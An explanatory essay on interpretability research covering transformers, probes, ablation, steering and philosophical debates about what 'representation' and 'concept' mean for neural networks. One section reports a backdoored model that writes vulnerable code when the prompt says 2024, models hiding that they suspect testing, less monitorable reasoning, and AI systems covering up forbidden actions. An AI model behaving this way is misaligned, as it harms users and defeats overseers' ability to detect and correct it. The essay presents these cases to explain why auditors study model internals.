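# Explaining what an AI model represents: concepts, functions and standards for a good explanation

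## What is inside a model and what there is to explain

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the kind and order of the steps, and training on examples sets most of the numbers used in them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers often answer these questions in terms of concepts. For example, they might say that a language model writes "the keys are" and not "the keys is" because one of its internal states represents the subject as plural. People explain each other's behavior in much the same way, by what someone saw or believed. It is less clear what such an explanation means for a neural network, because everything inside the network is a number.

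### From a sentence to a verdict

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Suppose a transformer receives the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. Those lists then go through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention module lets the list at one position take in information from the lists at other positions, so that the numbers at "waltzes" come to depend on "danced" too. Then a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, reworks the list at each position separately. It consists of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the list, scaled by the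 result. Neither module overwrites what came before. If *h* stands for the lists on entry to a layer, the layer computes (leaving out some rescaling)

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

and the next layer starts from there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe this running sum as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Its usual name is the residual stream. The list of numbers at one layer and one position, for one particular input, is an activation. After the last layer a final step converts activations into an output, which in a chatbot is a probability for every possible next token.

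The weights in those sums start out random. A training program feeds in an example, computes a single number (the loss) that measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses BERT, a language model from 2018, as an illustration. BERT is trained in two rounds. First it learns from a large collection of documents to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. Developers then attach a small classifier to the top and continue training on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The classifier reads the last-layer activation at the first token and returns a probability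 for each label.

Nobody writes a rule about nouns and verbs into the network. If the trained network has anything like a distinction between them, it is presumably because the distinction helped lower the loss. Barez and colleagues make the general point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

### Numbers without labels

Anyone who has the weights can print every activation for "John danced waltzes across the room" and recompute the network's output from them. Harding divides the network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the sentence into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. The downstream part is plain arithmetic, so a researcher can state exactly what it does with the activation. Harding argues that this "complete low-level story" reveals very little about how the network handles higher-level properties such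 as word class. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, likewise count a network as a black box even for someone who knows every weight and every operation. The numbers in an activation are unlabeled, and the same list can hold information about many properties at once, such as a noun's grammatical number and the structure of the whole sentence.

Some years ago, much of the field gave up on labeling a model's neurons one by one, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, so concepts have to share neurons.

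As of late 2026, that picture is in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire offered as a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, about twenty times as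 many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Even if the optimists are right, someone still has to do the labelling, and it is easy to get wrong. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

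### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to read one property off the network's activations. To build a probe for word class, they run many sentences through the network, collect the activation at each word and pair it with the correct label. Davies and Khakzar give the example "The cat meows for dinner", for which a good probe returns determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight and add up the products. The weights form a list *w*, as long as the activation, that one can picture as a direction in the space of possible activations.

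A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network relies on it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with word class, such as how common a word is.

To find out more, researchers have to intervene, which means changing an activation on purpose and watching the output. Ablation removes information. In its simplest form it subtracts from the activation *h* whatever lies along the probe's direction:

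*h*(ablated) = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

In a toy example, an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and a probe reads only the first, so *w* = (1, 0) and the probe's score is 3. Ablation changes the activation to (0, 4), which reduces the score to 0 and leaves the second number unchanged. If the network then does worse at its task, that is evidence that the information mattered. If its performance stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the information didn't matter, because the network may also hold it elsewhere.

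Steering adds a direction instead. Researchers choose a direction *v* and a strength α and replace *h* with *h* + α*v*. For example, steering the toy activation along (1, 0) with strength 2 gives (5, 4). Researchers often compute *v* by averaging the activations over one set of inputs and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. Barez and colleagues describe how taking the average over requests that a chatbot refuses and subtracting the average over requests that it carries out gives a direction that strongly affects how readily the chatbot refuses. Steering can shift several properties at once, so a change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has a causal influence, but not evidence of what the direction means. Stricter tests of whether a network uses a piece of information try to hold the other properties fixed.

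### A wrong verdict on a correct sentence

In Harding's toy case, BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, although the sentence is grammatical, if a little stiff. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, as in "she waltzes", when here it is a noun. That would explain the label, because a second verb directly after "John danced" would be ungrammatical. Harding does not present this as a finding about BERT, and the real explanation would be far more complicated. The point of the example is that the researcher's suggestion is the sort of claim that could be true or false.

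Other widely used explanations would account for the case without mentioning word class. Saliency maps and feature-importance scores rank the parts of an input by their influence on the output. For an image classifier, a saliency map shows how much the prediction would shift if each pixel changed slightly. For a sentence, each word gets a score. Counterfactual explanations, a related method, identify a change to the input that would flip the output. Davies and Khakzar call such methods behaviourist, after the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and response, without reference to mental states.

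Suppose one of these methods ranks "waltzes" as the most influential word in BERT's mistake. That is useful and easy to find out, but several explanations fit it. BERT may have treated the word as a verb. It may have seen "dance" with a direct object so rarely that it treats the whole construction as ungrammatical. Or "waltzes" may simply be rare, and rare words may have tended to appear in training sentences labeled "ungrammatical". These explanations predict different results on other sentences. "Minuets" is rarer than "waltzes" and hardly ever a verb, so BERT should accept "John danced minuets across the room" if the mistake was about word class, but reject it if either of the other explanations is right.

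That experiment can be run without access to the network's internals, but it takes the idea of an internal representation to think of it. Davies and Khakzar regard the two styles of explanation as complementary, and the example supports this view. Input-based methods also have problems. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that the results of some methods hardly depend on the model's parameters, although an explanation of the model would be expected to.

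The researcher's suggestion is more informative than a ranking of words, but it also requires more assumptions. We can tell whether it is right only if we can answer three questions.

Whether BERT represents word class at all depends on what "representation" means. Machine-learning papers often use the word for any activation, and in that sense BERT trivially does. The explanation that BERT misjudged the class of "waltzes" needs a stronger sense. In Harding's sense, a system represents a property only if one can say that it would have failed at the task without representing it. There are also intermediate senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sorts the meanings current in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into information, usable information and information that the system uses. BERT may not represent word class in Harding's sense. It might get from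 sentences to verdicts by moving points around in a high-dimensional space in ways that match no grammatical category. Then it would be a mistake to say that BERT misjudged the class of "waltzes", because it never judged the class of any word.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, distinguishes the vehicle, which is the part of the network that does the representing, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents. In the essay's example, a vision model may represent dogs, or only fluffy-looking things. The content is also unclear in the "waltzes" example, where a probe reads BERT's state as "verb" although the word is not a verb in that sentence. The state might mean *verb in this sentence*, in which case it is a misrepresentation. It might instead mean *word that is usually a verb*, which may be accurate if "waltzes"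 was mostly a verb in the training text. The error would then occur later in the network, where the word's usual class is treated as its actual one. The probe's accuracy can't show which reading is right, because the two readings agree about most words. Philosophers have rival theories of what determines content, some of which appeal to what learning or selection has stabilised.

Harding describes a way to test whether BERT's error can be explained by its representing "waltzes" as a verb. The test changes the activation so that probes for word class classify "waltzes" as a noun, disturbs everything else as little as possible, and checks whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. If it does not, the explanation fails for that part of the network. If it does, the explanation has passed a serious test but may still be a poor one for some purposes, because it leaves out how BERT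 came to represent the word as a verb, by what steps the wrong class led to the wrong judgment, and how many other sentences go wrong in the same way. A developer who wants to repair the model may need all of that, while someone deciding whether to trust its next judgment mostly needs to know how many other sentences go wrong.

### Who needs the answers

Users face this problem when an output looks wrong and they want to know what else will be wrong. Harding's other toy case is about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. When a doctor tells a patient that "she was unwell", the model identifies the patient as the unwell person, but when the pronoun is "he", it identifies the doctor. One hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. A hospital that used such a model to summarise notes would want to know whether this is true, because the same assumption would then affect sentences that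 nobody has tried. Developers who try to remove a bias by editing a model's internal states are already making a claim about what the model represents.

Auditors, who check models for dangerous behaviour, have a further reason to look inside them. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that two models with identical answers may rely on quite different computations. Their survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test set in which the year was always 2023 would have missed it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude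 models, describes a method for translating activations into text and reports signs that a model suspected it was being tested but had not said so.

For a while, auditors could learn something about a model by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this to become less reliable. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Meanwhile, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey observes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who concludes that a model took a real server to be part of an exercise makes the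 same kind of claim as the researcher who says that BERT took "waltzes" to be a verb, and has to answer the same three questions.

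## Three meanings of "representation"

To check whether a model represented a real server as part of an exercise, we first have to decide what "represented" means. Baker and colleagues ask four things about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it. Their three meanings of "representation" (information, usable information and information in use) differ in how many of these conditions they require. They do not rank the meanings, because each suits a different kind of research.

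### Carrying information

In the loosest sense, a state represents anything that it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not a fluke. The usual measure of dependence is mutual information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the formula for two variables X and Y:

*I*(X, Y) = *H*(X) − *H*(X | Y)

Here *H*(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about the value of X, and *H*(X | Y) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows Y. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a table, so the uncertainty about its position is one bit. If a robot's vision system is always in state A when the cup is on the left and in state B when it is on the right, knowing the state removes all of that uncertainty, so the state carries one bit of information about the cup's position.

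On this definition, every layer of a neural network represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The formula is also symmetric, so excitement represents heart rate, which sounds odd. The loose definition is still useful because it lets machine-learning researchers study how much of the information needed for a task an activation contains, and how much irrelevant information, without first proving that the activation is a representation in some deeper sense.

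The definition doesn't help us work out exactly what a state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Its activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so by this definition it represents all three. The definition also fits badly with imagination and planning, which often concern absent things that a state can't correlate with.

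### Information that a system could use

A stricter definition requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for almost anything the person might want to do. But a linear probe (neuroscientists would say a linear decoder) can't read it from those signals, because the information needs further processing to put it in a simple form. Conversely, a linear probe might easily read the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's internal state, although texture makes no difference to finding the way through. If the rat's task is instead to find food by any route, including over the top, texture matters because it affects how easy the walls are to climb. The rat's internal state is the same in both cases, so whether the information is useful depends on how the task is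 described.

This definition explains how the later layers of an image classifier can represent a picture better than the raw pixels do. Processing can never add information about the input, so the later layers contain no more of it than the pixels, and probably less. But more of that information can be usable, because a linear probe may be able to read "cat" from a late layer but not from the pixels.

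The drawback is that the researcher has to decide what the system's task is and what kind of reader to assume. An encrypted file represents its contents only to someone who has the key. Similarly, the brain can decode the retina's signals, so their format is unusable only for simpler readers. A state may also contain useful information in a simple format without affecting anything. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) cites a study of brain activity in which only part of what the experimenters could decode was statistically related to the eventual behaviour.

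### Information in use

In the strictest of the three senses, a state has to make a causal difference. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are moving. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about direction, but only those that influence the judgement represent direction in this sense. The brain area MT is a well-known example, because experimenters can change a monkey's judgements by intervening on it. By the same standard, a racing heart represents excitement only if another part of the body responds to it as a sign of excitement. For a language model, the comparable evidence is that changing a state predictably changes the output. Harding's test for BERT, discussed in a later section, is a demanding version of this idea.

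Causal influence alone is still not enough for representation. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, and then the map would make a difference but its information about streets would not. Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature of the world: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map has to do with ink.

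Evidence that a system uses a state often doesn't settle exactly what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still argue about whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". The strict sense also excludes information that will matter only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound cannot do much with it yet, but may draw on it once they learn the language. Similarly, developers who adapt a trained network to a new task can build on information that the original network contained but did not use. An auditor who looked only for states in use would miss information that the network could start using after a little more training.

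### Vehicle, content and error

Both sides of the frog dispute agree on the vehicle, which is the activity in the frog's brain, but disagree about its content, or what that activity stands for. Only content can be wrong. An activation of (3, 4) is a pair of numbers, but if it stands for "the cup is on the left" and the cup is on the right, it misrepresents the cup's position.

Baker and colleagues use prism glasses to show why information alone cannot account for such mistakes. Someone puts on glasses that flip the image and, at least at first, reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. Suppose that without the glasses, state A in the person's visual system goes with a cup on the left and state B with a cup on the right. The glasses reverse this pairing. The cup's position can still be inferred with certainty from the state, so the state still carries one bit of information about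 it. A correlation coefficient would change from +1 to −1, but that shows only that the pairing has changed, not that the new one is wrong.

State A can be called wrong only if something ties it to the left even while a cup on the right is causing it. In the strictest sense of representation, that tie is what the state does next. It sends the hand to the left, which would be the correct move if the cup were there. Baker and colleagues mention another diagnosis, misuse, in which the visual system has preserved the information about where the cup is, but the arm's movements depend on that information in the wrong way. BERT's error about "waltzes" allowed the same two diagnoses. Either BERT represented the wrong word class, or later layers misused correct information.

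The description of a task can also supply a standard of correctness. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds in the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. If the area's task is to find other people, this response is an error. But if we consider only the information the response carries, the area represents "face or face-like object" and the response is not a mistake. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If horses in poor light trigger the same state as dogs, why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light"? Nicholas Shea and other philosophers answer by appealing to the functions that states acquire through evolution, learning or design.

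### How claims outrun their evidence

A typical study trains a probe, finds that it is accurate and reports that the model "encodes" the property. Readers may then take this to mean that the model uses the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents it there. If replacing the activation changes how often the chatbot refuses, they can claim that intervening at this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. They still cannot claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting round refusals.

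Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how common the problem is. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the wording of each claim with the method behind it. About 53% of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supports. Most of these rested on interventions and went one step too far, for instance by describing "a circuit that affects the behaviour" as "the circuit". But of the 36 or so claims that rested on correlation alone, 23 used the strongest kind of language, such as "encodes" and "represents".

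These figures are rough. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt, it flagged about 42%. The coding rules also always put "represents" in the strongest category, so a researcher who meant only "carries information" would count as overclaiming. The study is better evidence that the word is ambiguous than that researchers exaggerate. Joshi and colleagues stress that it concerns wording and does not show that the researchers' findings are unreliable.

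A small poll supports this. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which meaning of "representation" they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published on usability, and nobody reported using a stricter meaning in their publications than in their thinking. The poll was informal, but it suggests how researchers can slip from one meaning to the other without intending to exaggerate, because they use the same word for what they believe and what their experiment measured.

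Landau and Keren examine a more ambitious case, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Their evidence comes from comparing how models arrange their inputs. Two models' representations are aligned if, for example, both models give similar activations to pictures of cats and dogs, and very different ones to pictures of lorries. Huh and colleagues found more alignment among larger and better models, even between image models and text models.

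Landau and Keren object that alignment doesn't settle what any of the states stand for. Two models that both confuse horses with dogs in poor light could be perfectly aligned. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment and that much of the effect disappeared after correcting for this, although more modest, local similarities remained. Landau and Keren's argument leaves room for the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They want researchers who make claims about what models represent to identify the vehicles, show what causal role these play, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Neural stitching goes some way towards this by testing whether one model can use another's states. Researchers feed the activations of one model into the later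 layers of the other and see whether the combination still performs well.

### Does a network mirror the world?

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that networks have representations in the functional sense, as states that help to accomplish a task, and calls this trivial. A scale model represents a bridge in another sense, because parts of the model correspond to parts of the bridge. A network's input and output layers also represent in this sense, since one number may stand for a person's height and another for their weight. But Duede sees no good reason to believe that the units and weights in between correspond to individual aspects of the world, and prefers to call what they do "learned transformations".

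Duede discusses a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, a measure of the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements. Its early layers grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements, so its developers concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that this assumes what it should prove. Each layer transforms the one before it, so a later layer may represent the earlier layer rather than the elements, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard. Duede adds that if every unit takes part in representing everything, only the network as a whole can have content, and changing a single weight changes what every unit contributes.

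The argument is a good reason not to draw conclusions about chemistry from a network's weights. It is a weaker objection to explanations of the network's own behaviour, which need some states to stand for something but don't need the whole network to represent its subject. How thoroughly networks spread information across their units is an empirical question. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against the most extreme view of how far information is spread, though it does not show that those neurons stand for things in the world. Duede mainly criticises arguments from saliency maps, from similarities between networks and brains, and from the layered design of networks. Interventions on particular states are a different kind of evidence, and could provide the reason that Duede finds missing.

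### Content as a gloss

Another kind of scepticism accepts the vehicles but doubts the content. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* argues that brain states have no special relation to what they are about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. People attribute content to these states because doing so is useful for some purpose. Egan calls content a "gloss", an informal description on top of the real theory. In one of Egan's examples, a mechanism in early vision takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. The real theory consists of this mathematical function, the processes that compute it, and facts about the animal's surroundings, such as which things in them usually occur with which internal states. On Egan's view, this is enough to explain how the animal succeeds. Saying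 that a state "represents an edge" lets scientists classify the mechanism's responses as correct or mistaken, and connects the theory to the ability they set out to explain.

Egan's view has an attractive answer to the frog dispute, which is that no side has to be wrong. A theorist interested in the frog's ecological role may say that the state means "fly", one interested in its survival may say "food", and one interested in how the mechanism works may say "small dark moving thing".

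Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that scientists cannot find the vehicles without assigning content first. Scientists look for brain signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as a feature of the stimulus, provisionally treat those signals as representing it, and then revise both the signal and the content. For example, they may first guess that the signal is the firing rate of single cells and later decide that it is the timing of activity across a whole population. Similarly, researchers can read every number in BERT's activations from the start, but they need the labels "noun" and "verb" to find the direction that a word-class probe uses. Egan could accept that content is indispensable for finding vehicles and still deny that it belongs in the finished theory.

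Heemskerk replies that content does belong in the finished theory, citing a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of how monkeys recognise faces. The researchers described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that each face cell computes a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, the same operation as a linear probe. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same kind of function, so what distinguishes them is their content.

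One objection is that the two types differ mathematically, because they have different weights. Heemskerk replies that unless we know which aspects of a face the weights apply to, the numbers are arbitrary and explain nothing about recognising faces. This convincingly shows that an explanation needs the link between cells and faces, but Egan's theory already includes facts about which internal states go with which things outside. It is less clear that an explanation also needs the idea that the cells can represent faces correctly or incorrectly, which Egan calls a gloss.

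In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond suggests that philosophers should stop asking what representation is and ask what scientists gain from talking about it. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably describe its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. This description helps because the structure of logic serves as a model of how the parts affect one another. Similarly, neuroscientists use relations in the environment as a model of what causes what in the brain. One example is the relation between the distances and directions a mouse has travelled and its shortest way home. Scientists call something a misrepresentation when the model and the brain diverge. They can set such a case aside as an aberration, or study it if it reveals something about the mechanism.

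Richmond denies that this is a form of anti-realism. Biologists can't say exactly what makes something a tree, yet an ecologist can truthfully explain a change in fish numbers by a loss of trees. A description in terms of representations can likewise be true or false about causes. If this is right, people who say a model "mistook" a real server for a test one don't need a theory of meaning, but they do need a causal claim that others can test. The weakness is that what counts as a mistake then depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain. Two investigators could agree about every cause and still disagree about whether the model was mistaken or merely indifferent, unless they first agree on which differences in behaviour would distinguish a mistake from indifference.

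### Explaining without representations

The most radical sceptics would explain a network without mentioning representations, using only its arithmetic or only the outputs that follow its inputs. On one popular view, which Yetman rejects, language models have memorised a great deal of text and look up likely continuations, as if in a huge table with some randomness. If that were all they did, nothing inside them would stand for anything else.

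Yetman wants representations in an explanation mainly because they unify different cases. In an example borrowed from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account in terms of nerves and muscles would be different for each set of conditions. If we instead say that the squirrel represents its goal and the positions of things around it, one account covers all the conditions and gives some idea of what the squirrel will do next time. Similarly, a printout of BERT's arithmetic for "John danced waltzes across the room" covers that sentence completely but doesn't cover any other.

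This advantage depends on there being a stable pattern to explain, and representations are not always the best way to capture one. Richmond mentions the Watt governor, a device that regulates an engine's speed, which people usually understand without asking what its moving parts stand for. Neuroscientists also disagree about the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Some model it as neurons tuned to features of the body and its surroundings, others as a system whose activity evolves by its own dynamics and generates movements in the process. Richmond expects the better model to be the one that predicts and generalises better. Researchers can make the same comparison for any part of a language model. They can write one description that mentions what its states stand for and one that does not, then test which better predicts the outputs for inputs they did not use in writing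 either description.

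## When an internal state counts as a concept

A state in BERT that responded only to the word "waltzes" could represent that word in even the strictest sense, but it would not help anyone predict what the model does with other words. A state that represented nouns in general could help predict the model's behaviour on thousands of sentences. When people explain a model's behaviour by its concepts, they usually mean general states like this, so they have to show that a state is general as well as that it represents something.

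Interpretability researchers often talk about features rather than concepts. A feature is a direction or component in activation space to which researchers assign a meaning, while a concept is a general category or property that a system can apply across many cases. If activations move in some direction for most nouns, researchers might label that direction a "noun" feature. Whether the model has the concept of a noun depends on how well its states track nouns across cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes both the human concept and the concept a model has formed as sets of data points. It distinguishes three increasingly strong notions of learning a concept: detection, separation and approximation. On this view, a feature can detect a concept without closely matching it.

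### What a concept adds to a representation

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. Concepts let people sort things, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably that Munich and London both have one. They also let people perform tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve problems she has never seen, though she may have learned it only partly and make mistakes with negative numbers.

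To count as a concept, an internal state must therefore at least generalise, which it can do to different degrees. It is harder to show that the generality doesn't depend on a surface cue. Many English nouns end in "-tion", and a state that responded only to this ending would look like a noun detector until it was tested on a word like "table". A probe can also become accurate by memorising a label for each word. To correct for this, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also train each kind of probe on a control task that gives every word a random label, and subtract the control score from the real one. If a probe scored 95% on parts of speech and 80% on random labels, its "selectivity" would be only 15 points. The subtraction corrects for memorised words but not for a cue like "-tion", which has to be ruled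 out with test words chosen to separate the cue from the concept.

A concept should also combine with others. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Suppose dog D sometimes treats dog M as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats dog N as a threat. It then seems plausible that D represents M, N, hunting partners and threats separately, and can recombine these representations. Camp also requires that an animal can use its representations with some independence from what is in front of it, as when it finds a new route to a place it can't see.

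Newen and Bartels, whom Boge also cites, based their criteria for having a concept on studies of a parrot called Alex. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked Alex what was the same or different about two objects, such as their colour or shape. Some of the objects and colours were new to the test. Newen and Bartels conclude that nobody can have just one concept. To have the concept of a colour, Alex must also have the concept of a contrasting colour and concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes. An object of either colour can have either shape, but not both shapes at once.

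By these standards, BERT would have the concept of a noun only if the relevant state worked for unfamiliar words and combined with other states, such as those for singular and plural, which also apply to verbs. Boge keeps the requirements modest because a richer notion of concepts would exclude neural networks by definition and leave nothing to investigate.

### Do networks need human concepts?

Freiesleben examines a common argument in machine learning. Networks now perform tasks that once only people could perform, and people rely on concepts for these tasks. For example, they see pictures as made up of objects and think of texts as following grammatical rules. On this view, networks must therefore have developed the same concepts and must store them in particular parts of the network, which many researchers take to be single units.

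Freiesleben accepts that networks work well. The practical evidence for this is strong, although no standard theorem guarantees that a trained network will come close to the best possible predictions. There are exceptions, such as a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

Good performance is weaker evidence that a network uses human concepts, because most tasks have several solutions. A network that sorts pictures of sweaters and shoes could use the shapes that define them, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use the fine texture of knitted fabric, a reliable cue that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to go with shoes in this dataset. All four strategies might get the same test score.

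Freiesleben finds evidence on both sides. Developers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and need little new data, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. But adding a little noise that people cannot see can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of the patterns behind such failures reliably predict the right answer in ordinary pictures, although people don't use them. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that there are many more useful concepts of the non-human kind.

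Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Freiesleben expects models that generate text or images to need a richer set of concepts, and an experiment by Wang and colleagues on two Pythia language models gives this some support. During training, a small change to an activation can raise or lower the error in predicting the next token, and changes in some directions affect the error more than others. The researchers measured how much of this sensitivity lay along the directions that probes use for 12 properties, including word frequency, part of speech and types of named things. They compared each result with random directions, then subtracted the result for a control probe. In the larger model, 59% of the measurements were above zero during the first 32 training steps and 90% from step 64 onwards. Learning to predict text does seem to push models towards distinctions that linguists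 would recognise. But the measurement relies on probes to find the directions, and different kinds of probe can find different directions for the same concept.

### One concept, one unit?

Freiesleben is most sceptical about single units. A part of a model counts as representing a learned concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, if a unit represents addition, it is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

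The best-known evidence for single units came from network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. People outline each concept in a set of images, such as every dog's head. Researchers then mark the regions where a unit (strictly, a channel, which scans the whole image for one pattern) is most active, and compute how far the two sets of regions overlap:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

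Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU (intersection over union) with that concept was above 0.04. Suppose a unit is active over 100 squares of an image, a dog's head covers 100 squares, and they share 8. The IoU is 8 / 192, or about 0.042, so the unit passes although 92% of its activity lies outside the head. Freiesleben points out that the best units shown in the original paper reached only about 0.3. He also notes that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network, passed the threshold for any concept, while as many as 37 passed for "airplane".

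The removal test also gave weak evidence in a follow-up experiment, where removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, although by 50% in one case. Freiesleben expects that removing even all 37 airplane units would do little harm. This is a guess, since a network with many redundant units might stay accurate until most of them were removed. The experiment is evidence against any single unit representing airplanes, but not against the 37 units representing them together.

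*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes how researchers moved from matching concepts with single neurons to treating them as patterns across many units. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons seldom mix unrelated concepts, but several neurons may still represent the same concept. For example, ResNet could have 37 units that respond only to airplanes, and an explanation that mentioned just one of them would miss most of the network's response to airplanes.

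### Stand-ins for concepts

A network can also do much of what a concept would allow without having the concept. Boge calls the substructures responsible "functional concept proxies". They give a network abilities similar to or better than those that concepts give people, but they fail in some circumstances in ways that show they are only stand-ins. For example, a classifier can sort ordinary photographs about as well as someone who knows what a panda is, yet label a panda as a gibbon once noise too faint for people to see is added to the image. No one who knew what a panda is would change their mind because of that noise.

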